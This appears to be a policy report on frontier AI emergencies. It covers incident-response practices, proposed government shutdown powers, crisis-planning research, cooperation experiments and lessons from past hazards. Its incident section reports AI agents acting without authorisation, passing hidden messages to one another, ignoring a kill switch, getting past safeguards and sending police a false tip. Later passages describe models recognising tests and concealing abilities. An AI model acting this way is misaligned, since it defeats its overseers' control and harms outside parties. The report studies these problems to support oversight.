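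Since 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 but has not yet passed one. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks, but they lack the thresholds that trigger duties in Europe and California. China also wants a global AI cooperation organisation, and its top diplomat said in 2026 that it was working faster to establish one (Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*). The AI Futures Project wants the two powers to pause frontier research jointly, with ways to catch a country that cheats, but neither the proposed cooperation organisation nor the Manchester Compact yet offers this.

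## Frontier AI emergencies: incidents, response plans and shutdown powers

Most of these laws aim to make a dangerous failure less likely. Governments have done less to prepare for responding to one, when somebody would have to notice it, take charge and perhaps order a company to switch off a model. American officials and lawmakers were working on response plans and safety laws before a run of smaller failures came to light in the second half of 2026. Those failures made the work more urgent, and several proposals for shutdown powers followed.

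### What has happened so far

From July to October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside party, such as Australia's Medicare portal. The figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own count is over 80. Neither total measures how often agents misbehave, because both depend on what people noticed and how many tests the companies ran.

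In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together and left one another messages on disused web pages and old wikis. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* also describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" and got past several other safeguards before people stopped it by hand.

Anthropic's disclosures that autumn included a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The tip went undetected for 72 days. The company mainly blamed its test software and its own operations. After a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, some test machines were connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The mistake shows that a leading company can lose track of what its agents can reach, though a model that attacks what it believes is a practice target would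 not necessarily attack one it knew was real.

None of this amounts to the loss of control that people fear. The *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), reserves that term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". In 2026 people regained control, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that no incident caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has yet seen an AI system keep running for long against a determined effort to stop it.

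The incidents are better described as precursors, because they involve some of the behaviours that could make up a larger failure: agents exceeding their task, coordinating with one another and evading a shutdown. They do not show how likely the larger failure is. Japanese officials could count how many strong earthquakes had been followed by another within a week, but no such record exists for AI.

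### An official vocabulary

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The National Law Review sets out its two new definitions:

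- A **control incident** occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the rules or safeguards that an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge.
- A **near miss** is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, because the AI system is itself the source. It need not involve hacking; an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment. Near misses are worth recording because they should happen more often than full incidents, like the alarms that precede Dutch barrier closures.

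The definition excludes an agent that an attacker has taken over with hidden instructions, because that agent is doing what somebody told it to do. This separates two different problems, but investigators may not know at first which one they have, and the victim needs help in either case. TechRadar's contributor objects that the practices are written for AI developers, although none of the outside parties affected was training or testing an agent at the time.

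The practices follow an incident through five stages:

| Stage | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach, hold drills, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and keep agents away from the monitoring systems and logs |
| Respond | Preserve the evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
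| Recover | Restart only after checking that containment works and that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Tell the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

These practices are all voluntary, but they will probably become a benchmark for judging, possibly in court, whether a company acted reasonably, according to an article in the National Law Review. NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and set up a standing group to exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

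### How long it takes for anyone to find out

Companies must still meet existing legal duties, such as reporting some cyberattacks to CISA. The agencies also ask them to share control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA. The final practice is to tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

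AI companies have been slow to report incidents so far. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had caused in May. California's SB 53 does little to speed up reporting because it covers only incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains.

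In November a state report recommended widening the reporting duty and cutting the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline would help when a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it. It would not have helped with the false tip in Philadelphia until somebody noticed it, so detection practices may matter more than reporting practices.

### Plans for regaining control

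In 2025, RAND published several studies, summarised by Gruetzemacher, on what to do after losing control of an AI system. Somani and colleagues focused on preparing and coordinating organisations. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that governments should start planning urgently and outlined how to begin. Vermeer examined last resorts for stopping an AI system worldwide, including shutting down the internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area.

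Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, such as many trading agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, breaking the connection may be enough. For such accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too far. Circuit breakers act quickly, reset easily and would take little political effort to install now.

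An AI system working against its operators could adapt to each countermeasure, so he recommends a series of steps that officials authorise one at a time. They might first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks or deny the system computing power. In the worst case, they would cut off electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. They should not reverse these steps until they have dealt with the threat, since dormant copies of the system could restart.

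The most extreme measures would themselves kill people, for example by cutting power to life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food supplies, medicine supplies and power grids in advance. That would reduce the harm from a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one in time. These preparations would also help in other disasters, which makes them easier to justify for a hazard that may never arrive.

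The framework is an untested proposal. It sets aside detection and verification, but its graded steps are of little use if officials do not know they should take the first one. Detection and verification were weak points in 2026, when a false report to the police went unnoticed for more than two months.

### A registry of planned responses

Even good plans can conflict if a company, its cloud provider and a government each write theirs alone. Mengesha's proposed registry of if-then plans would let a public authority compare them before an emergency. An independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios. The scenarios could be public, but only the organisations that need the plans would have access to them, since a published plan might help an attacker.

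Better plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha concedes that companies might still file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. Regular exercises would help expose both problems. The smallest version he thinks worthwhile includes these exercises, a set of scenarios, some willing participants and a body to review the plans.

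Mengesha draws on older systems for other hazards. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within fixed times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for describing nuclear accidents. Those systems took decades to develop. Mengesha argues that AI governance cannot wait for the kind of crisis that usually leads to such institutions, and that it can begin without a worldwide agreement. A single country, or two allies, could run a registry and connect it to others later.

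### What a government would need to be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which abilities a government would need across many possible AI crises, rather than trying to forecast the most likely one. The Dutch took a similar approach when they tested their defences against fixed rises in sea level.

They began with four threats: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat they chose three features with two possible values, such as whether somebody intended the outcome. This gave up to eight combinations per threat, and the final set contained 28 scenarios. They then listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model.

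For each capability and scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions. Would the capability meet a need? Could a competent government provide it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings, depending on its priorities:

- Under a "no-regret" rule, which looks for capabilities that help without serious side effects, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top.
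- Under a rule that counts only capabilities able to decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing deployed models did best, at 32 per cent.

Coordination is thus useful in most crises but seldom ends one, whereas containment matters in fewer crises but can be decisive.

Preparation looked necessary for 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. To see why that is worrying, suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, and that the chances are independent (both assumptions are invented). The chance of having all 12 ready is:

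0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent

A government could therefore do well on every item of a checklist and still probably fail in the emergency.

Mengesha and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and hold the ranking "lightly". The researchers who built the scenarios also did the rating, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A different team would have chosen other scenarios, and these fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. The method also leaves out triggers, so it can help identify which capabilities a government should have, but not when to fund them.

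Two of their recommendations depend little on whether the numbers are right. Governments could decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little. In the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, officials built their networks of contacts after the emergency had started.

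### Britain's two-year horizon

Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public version of the assessment treats AI as a chronic problem, not a possible sudden emergency.

A two-year limit keeps officials from spending their time on remote possibilities, but preparing for a hazard can take longer than that. If the government needs three years to build a new response capability and the hazard enters the assessment two years before it arrives, the government will be a year late. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast already puts a superhuman AI researcher within the two years. But the assessment also needs an estimate of likelihood, which experts dispute.

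Ranking risks by likelihood can mislead even when the forecast is roughly right. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus spread widely by people without symptoms. Britain has since begun a separate assessment of its general ability to respond to emergencies, which covered 23 capabilities in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues think this assessment is the natural place to plan for AI, but found no department responsible for doing so. The Cabinet committee that Burnham announced in November could assign that responsibility.

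### Who could order a shutdown

American lawmakers are also considering a more drastic measure, the power to stop a model. The government has already interrupted two models with a law written for another purpose. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the restrictions were lifted, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The new proposals would create powers specifically for catastrophic risk:

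| Proposal | Evidence needed | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations (18 November) | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials, with court review afterwards | Officials withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed |
| SAFE AI Act outline (19 November) | A "serious and immediate danger" | The sponsors' announcement names no official | The announcement gives no rule |
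| FRONTIER Act (23 July) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | News summaries give no rule |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Presumably when the court lifts its order |

California's recommendations are the most detailed. Officials could intervene when a company refused to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the state's emergency office would investigate after every order, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. Developers would also have to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down.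 A shutdown order only works if the developer can carry it out, and the OpenAI agent that ignored its kill switch shows that this can't be assumed.

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House proposed the SAFE AI Act. They promise "targeted emergency authority" and due process, and their bill would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a long draft that was split into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development of AI, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

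Including development matters because most of the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing. A power that only blocked a model's release would have come too late for Hugging Face. But an order to a developer cannot stop a copy already running on somebody else's computers. Stopping that copy would require powers over cloud providers and cooperation with other countries.

None of these proposals is law. California's legislators return on 7 December, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote. Talks on a US Senate bill with a similar power had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican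 co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Waiting until danger is imminent

The trigger in all four proposals is an imminent or immediate danger, although California's would also cover a serious risk of losing control. In the terms used for dikes, the trigger is almost at the threshold, which is reasonable only if the response takes almost no time. Switching off a model on its developer's own servers might take minutes, but fixing weak security or poor monitoring could take months.

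Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, makes this criticism and wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". California's report partly addresses this by recommending independent tests throughout a model's development. The report would also let the state limit the use of AI to design new AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

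### The civil-liberties objection

Officials could also abuse a shutdown power. Many people use the same few AI models to write, study and work, and one official could cut them all off on evidence that the public might never see. A government could use the power to punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor, and could keep an emergency order in force long after the emergency. Mengesha and colleagues list the concentration of power as one of their four threats, and a poorly limited shutdown law could add to it.

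Anthropic's draft addresses this by requiring a judge to approve an order first. It would also bar every other federal agency from stopping a model. The safeguard may be sound even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting such orders. But the process would take time. An independent evaluator would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have to go to court, whereas participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond.

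California would let officials act first and let the company ask a court to suspend the order. This suits a fast emergency better, and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure gives a judge a definite test to apply. For instance, officials might have to explain why they stopped a whole model when disconnecting its agents from the internet would have been enough.

The rule for ending an order is weaker. Officials would withdraw it when the imminent danger had passed, but that may be hard to establish, as Japanese seismologists found when considering how to call off an earthquake warning. Officials also have a reason to wait, because they will be blamed for any harm if they restart a model too early but will face mainly complaints about lost business if they delay. Japan solved this with notices that expire after a week. A shutdown order could also lapse after a fixed period unless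 a judge renewed it on new evidence.

The federal practices also advise a company to replay the events that led to an incident and check that its new controls would have stopped them. A court could ask for the same demonstration before letting a company restart its model. The company would then have a way to get its model back, and officials would not have to prove that no danger remains.

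## What the cases share, and what carries over to frontier AI

Four questions apply to every case: what started the planning, what triggers action, who coordinates it, and what happened when the projections changed.

| Hazard | What started the planning | Trigger | Who coordinates | When projections changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise (Netherlands) | The 1953 flood, though the long-term plan of 2008 rested on a projection | Reviews every six years, and signposts without fixed values | The Delta Commissioner, who advises the cabinet | Dates moved, but the critical water levels stayed the same |
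| Ozone depletion | A chemical hypothesis in 1974 | Scheduled cuts, with a review at least every four years | The treaty's parties, with expert panels | Lower estimates stalled American controls in the early 1980s; later evidence led to faster cuts |
| Asteroid impact | Search programmes, helped by the Chelyabinsk explosion of 2013 | A 1 or 10 per cent chance of impact | IAWN for warnings, SMPAG for missions | The warning and the all-clear both followed agreed rules |
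| Earthquakes (Japan) | A scientific argument in 1976 and a smaller earthquake in 1978 | A predicted earthquake until 2017, now usually an observed one | The Meteorological Agency, with expert advisers | The government gave up prediction after almost 40 years |
| Atlantic circulation (Iceland) | New studies and a letter from scientists | None yet | The National Security Council | Studies still conflict, and Iceland is still assessing the risk |
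| Quantum code-breaking (United States) | A mathematical result in 1994 | Deadlines in 2030, 2031 and 2035 | The White House, with NIST's standards | Officials brought deadlines forward |
| Frontier AI: companies | Projections, from 2023 | Capability thresholds that each company sets | Each company | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and later delayed a training run |
| Frontier AI: governments | Projections, reinforced by incidents in 2026 | Computing power used in training (Europe and California) | No international body with authority | Efficient training left many new models below California's threshold |

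### Origins, declarations and revisions

Only Dutch flood policy began with a full-scale disaster. Work on ozone, encryption and the Atlantic circulation began with a projection. Near misses, or small versions of the feared event, spurred asteroid planning and the AI proposals of late 2026. A scientist's argument supplied the idea for Japan's law, and an earthquake elsewhere led parliament to pass it.

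Projections alone seldom persuaded governments to accept large costs. Something visible had usually happened first, such as Hurricane Katrina for the Dutch or the Antarctic ozone hole for the diplomats in Montreal. Encryption is the clearest exception, because the US government set deadlines for replacing the old algorithms before AI companies reported new weaknesses in them. But it was mostly telling its own agencies to replace software, which is easier than telling an industry to stop making its main product.

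Institutions can declare a trigger met most easily when the declaration causes little disruption. The asteroid network can issue a warning within days partly because the warning obliges nobody to act. In Japan, a declaration would have halted activity across a region, so the old law required more certainty than seismologists could provide. An AI company that declares its own threshold crossed must also bear the consequences, which gives it a reason to interpret the evidence as showing that the threshold has not been crossed.

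Plans built around a water level or an agreed procedure held up better when the science changed than plans built around a forecast. The American proposal of 1980 to limit all CFC production lapsed once the estimates fell, whereas the Dutch only had to change the dates in their plan. But a plan can last too long, as Japan's emergency plan did.

### Five differences that affect what transfers

AI can change faster than the measures meant to control it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling in under five months. At that rate it would double more than 14 times between two of the Dutch six-yearly reviews, so flood planning is a misleading guide to how often AI rules need revising. Encryption is the best guide to this problem. Officials knew that replacing it would take longer than any warning they could count on, so they set dates in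 advance and tried to make the next replacement quicker. But they had finished algorithms to adopt, whereas nobody yet has a proven way to keep much more capable AI under control.

The comparison with asteroids is most misleading about measurement. Each new observation of 2024 YR4 narrowed its possible positions, and three centres could check one another's estimates of the odds of impact. Tests of AI, however, have become less precise as models improve. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a model's average error in predicting text falls predictably with more computing power, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems when earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to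 resist AI for several years. The closest precedent is Japan's search for slow slip before an earthquake. Like the forecasters there, AI evaluators have no past case to check their tests against, because they have no record of a real loss of control.

AI companies also report on a hazard that they create. The Dutch Signal Group is a poor precedent for this, because its institutes gain nothing by hiding a rise in the sea. The ozone case is much closer, because countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11 when air monitoring showed that emissions were rising. AI oversight lacks a similar independent check, since a model may stay inside its developer's data centre for months, while a gas drifts to where anyone can sample it.

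The Atlantic case overstates how far patient monitoring can help with AI, because an ocean current does not change its behaviour when it is measured. AI models increasingly recognise tests, and their developers can train them to do well on whatever regulators measure. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. Asking a model more questions may never expose deception of this kind, so evaluators would have to examine its internal workings. The quantum code-breaking case carries over best, because planners prepared without waiting to see a working quantum computer. However, those planners had to allow only for people concealing such a computer, while an AI model might conceal its own abilities.

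Finally, some early steps are much easier to undo than others. A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot recall published weights. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. The Dutch decision to leave the Nieuwe Waterweg open for now is the best precedent, because it puts off the choice that would be hardest to reverse.

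SMPAG's decision to wait is a misleading precedent here, because the asteroid stayed on the same orbit while the agencies waited, whereas AI spreads in the meantime. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to Bernardi and colleagues. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had since trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the virus has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for strong measures can then weaken as the evidence improves, which is awkward for staged plans because they usually leave the most burdensome measures until last.

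### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

An agreement on AI limits would also have to hold among rivals who do not know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a simple version of this problem with 400 students in Magdeburg, divided into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Beforehand, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

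When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the threshold was known but the size of the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group contribution fell from about 151 chips to 77. Across the two versions with an uncertain threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so few chips that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of suffering it.

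In a second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. The results in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so the two studies probably share those 200 players.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
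|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
| 140–160 | None | 55 per cent |
| 135–165 | None | 46 per cent |
| 100–200 | None | 18 per cent |

Cooperation broke down about where the theory predicted. Suppose the other nine players have all bought their full share. A player who keeps back one €1 chip saves €0.95, allowing for the €0.05 that the chip would have returned. If the possible thresholds span W chips, keeping one back raises the chance of the loss by 1/W, at an expected cost of €15/W. Holding back therefore pays when:

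15 ÷ W < 0.95, or W > 15.8

With a range of 10 chips, withholding a chip costs a player €1.50 on average, so contributing is worthwhile. With a range of 20, withholding a chip costs €0.75 on average, and each player does better by letting the others contribute.

Real negotiators meet more than once, and their information may improve along the way. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90 per cent of what remained if the group's total contributions fell below a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

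| What groups knew | Average contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90 per cent |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30 per cent |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40 per cent |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70 per cent |

Contributions rose significantly after the precise warning but not after the vague one. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only 20 per cent of groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

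### What this implies for limits on AI

Companies and governments can agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and still fail to cooperate to prevent it. In the experiments, players cooperated when they did not know how bad the loss would be, but stopped when they did not know what would trigger it. Uncertainty about what would trigger an AI catastrophe is much closer to the widest range in the experiments than to the narrowest. If developers promised to stop "before the danger point", each would probably be tempted to assume that the point was a little further on.

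If the parties negotiated a number, such as a level of perplexity or computing power, they would at least know what they had agreed to. But crossing it would bring no automatic loss, because negotiators, not the hazard, would set the number. The parties would have to impose the penalty themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions made staying out expensive. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to join.

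Smaller steps might help too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which having to reach an intermediate target halfway through modestly improved groups' chance of reaching the final one. This mildly supports OpenAI's proposal of successive limits. A larger loss would also favor cooperation. By the formula above, raising the loss from €15 to €150 would move the dividing line from 15.8 chips to 158, putting even the widest range on the cooperative side. A developer that expects to lose everything in a disaster therefore has reason to hold back despite great uncertainty, as long as it believes its rivals will too.

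Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow down without being forced to. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which the firms can develop AI. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Take two firms that are level with each other and with safety. Keeping pace with safety forever is worth at least as much to them as racing forever if:

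risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing

Suppose profits would grow by 30 per cent a year in a race and safety research moves at half its maximum speed (both figures are invented). Firms would then gain more by racing until the risk of disaster from doing so reached about 15 per cent a year. This threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

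The firms always race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either can happen, so two firms might race even though both would prefer not to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar situation between countries, where each prefers a joint pause but fears being the only one to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see unreleased models.

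The firms in the model, however, know exactly where the safety threshold is, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that knowledge to be decisive. The model may therefore be too optimistic about firms that have to guess. The experiments may be too pessimistic, because a few large companies that deal with one another for years can punish a broken promise, unlike ten strangers playing once.

A pause also achieves more if rivals benefit from the safety research done during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses by a leading country, finds that it is important for safety knowledge to spread to the follower, though not essential under every assumption. Companies could share this research without first agreeing on a limit.

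### Judging a plan when nothing happens

Even a successful agreement might leave little proof that it worked, as the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) shows. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says the United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, including $8.5 billion in the federal government. Fox Business' *Y2K* reports that the research company IDC later put worldwide spending before 2000 at $308 billion. Very little then went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late and some credit card companies billed customers twice, but the committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

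In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) thinks most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. He relies heavily on the example of Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and which repaired little beyond its critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, but it had no more trouble than other countries. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, doing advance work only on the few systems that could not safely stop.

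The Senate committee judged the spending justified. It argued that countries that started late had learned from the early ones, made more repairs in the final two months than outsiders realised, and kept extra staff ready to run things by hand. Many had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. The Conversation adds that software companies sent out repairs worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing. Quiggin replies that if countries could borrow others' work so cheaply, Australia should have done the same instead of spending A$12 billion.

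That reply would work for one country but not for all of them, since somebody had to write the fixes. It is stronger against the checks that helped nobody else. In the later essay *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls officials examining fax machines and microwave ovens. Soon after the rollover, IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, according to Computerworld. That is between a fifth and a quarter of its estimates of total spending, which suggests that the programme was worthwhile but too large.

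Some of the excess was visible in time. Early in 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machines to fail. By the last quarter, tests had cut the estimate at least 2,000-fold, to 0.001 per cent. Consultants had also predicted that about a third of all failures would occur during 1999, and Quiggin took the lack of serious ones that year as evidence that few would follow. Evidence in the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Quiggin quotes, partly weakens this inference. In surveys before the date, over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, nearly all of which they had fixed without the public noticing.

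Few people had a reason to scale back. An official who advised waiting would get little credit for the money saved and much of the blame for a failure, while one who wanted everything checked could credit the checks for a quiet New Year. No one had much reason to report failures either. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Australia never compared the costs of its programme with its benefits.

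AI companies will face the same argument if they delay a model and no disaster follows. It will be harder to settle than it was for Y2K, which had a known cause and a fixed date after which everyone could see what had happened. The ozone treaty offers a better way to credit prevention, because scientists can measure the chlorine that remains and calculate how much larger the ozone hole would have been without the cuts. Before a delay, an AI developer could write down which failures it expects the extra work to prevent, then run the same tests on the model before and after that work. It would also need to record near misses, including embarrassing ones. These records could show whether the safeguards work, but not whether a catastrophe would have happened without them.

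### The case for and against analogies

Many researchers doubt that older hazards offer many lessons for AI, and they have argued most about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas few people disputed the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

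Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and show which mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works reviewed concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That warning applies to American companies that want to slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

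This defence makes it hard for an analogy to fail, because researchers can cite a past policy as a model if it worked or as a warning if it didn't. They can also choose among many nuclear episodes, each of which happened only once. An analogy is more useful when they state which feature it depends on, so others can check whether AI shares it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does this for deterrence. In its nuclear model, a state gains by striking first only if the prize is worth more than:

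(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here I is the cost of acting, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the first strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize must exceed 102. Doubling the damage raises that to 202, so a more destructive war gives a stronger reason to wait. In the paper's model of a race to general AI, the expected damage has no such effect, because the model assumes that waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leading firm does lower the risk, so fear of disaster can restrain both firms. The dispute is therefore about how a rival would respond to a pause, and it cannot be settled from nuclear history.

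Bernardi and colleagues borrow climate policy's distinction between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. For AI, adaptation would include better defences against cyberattacks and quicker repair of damaged infrastructure. They think it will become more important as more developers can build dangerous models and controlling each one gets harder. The comparison depends only on prevention being incomplete, and the defences would also be useful against human attackers. Adaptation would help less with an AI system that nobody can stop, because a society has to survive a loss to adapt to it.
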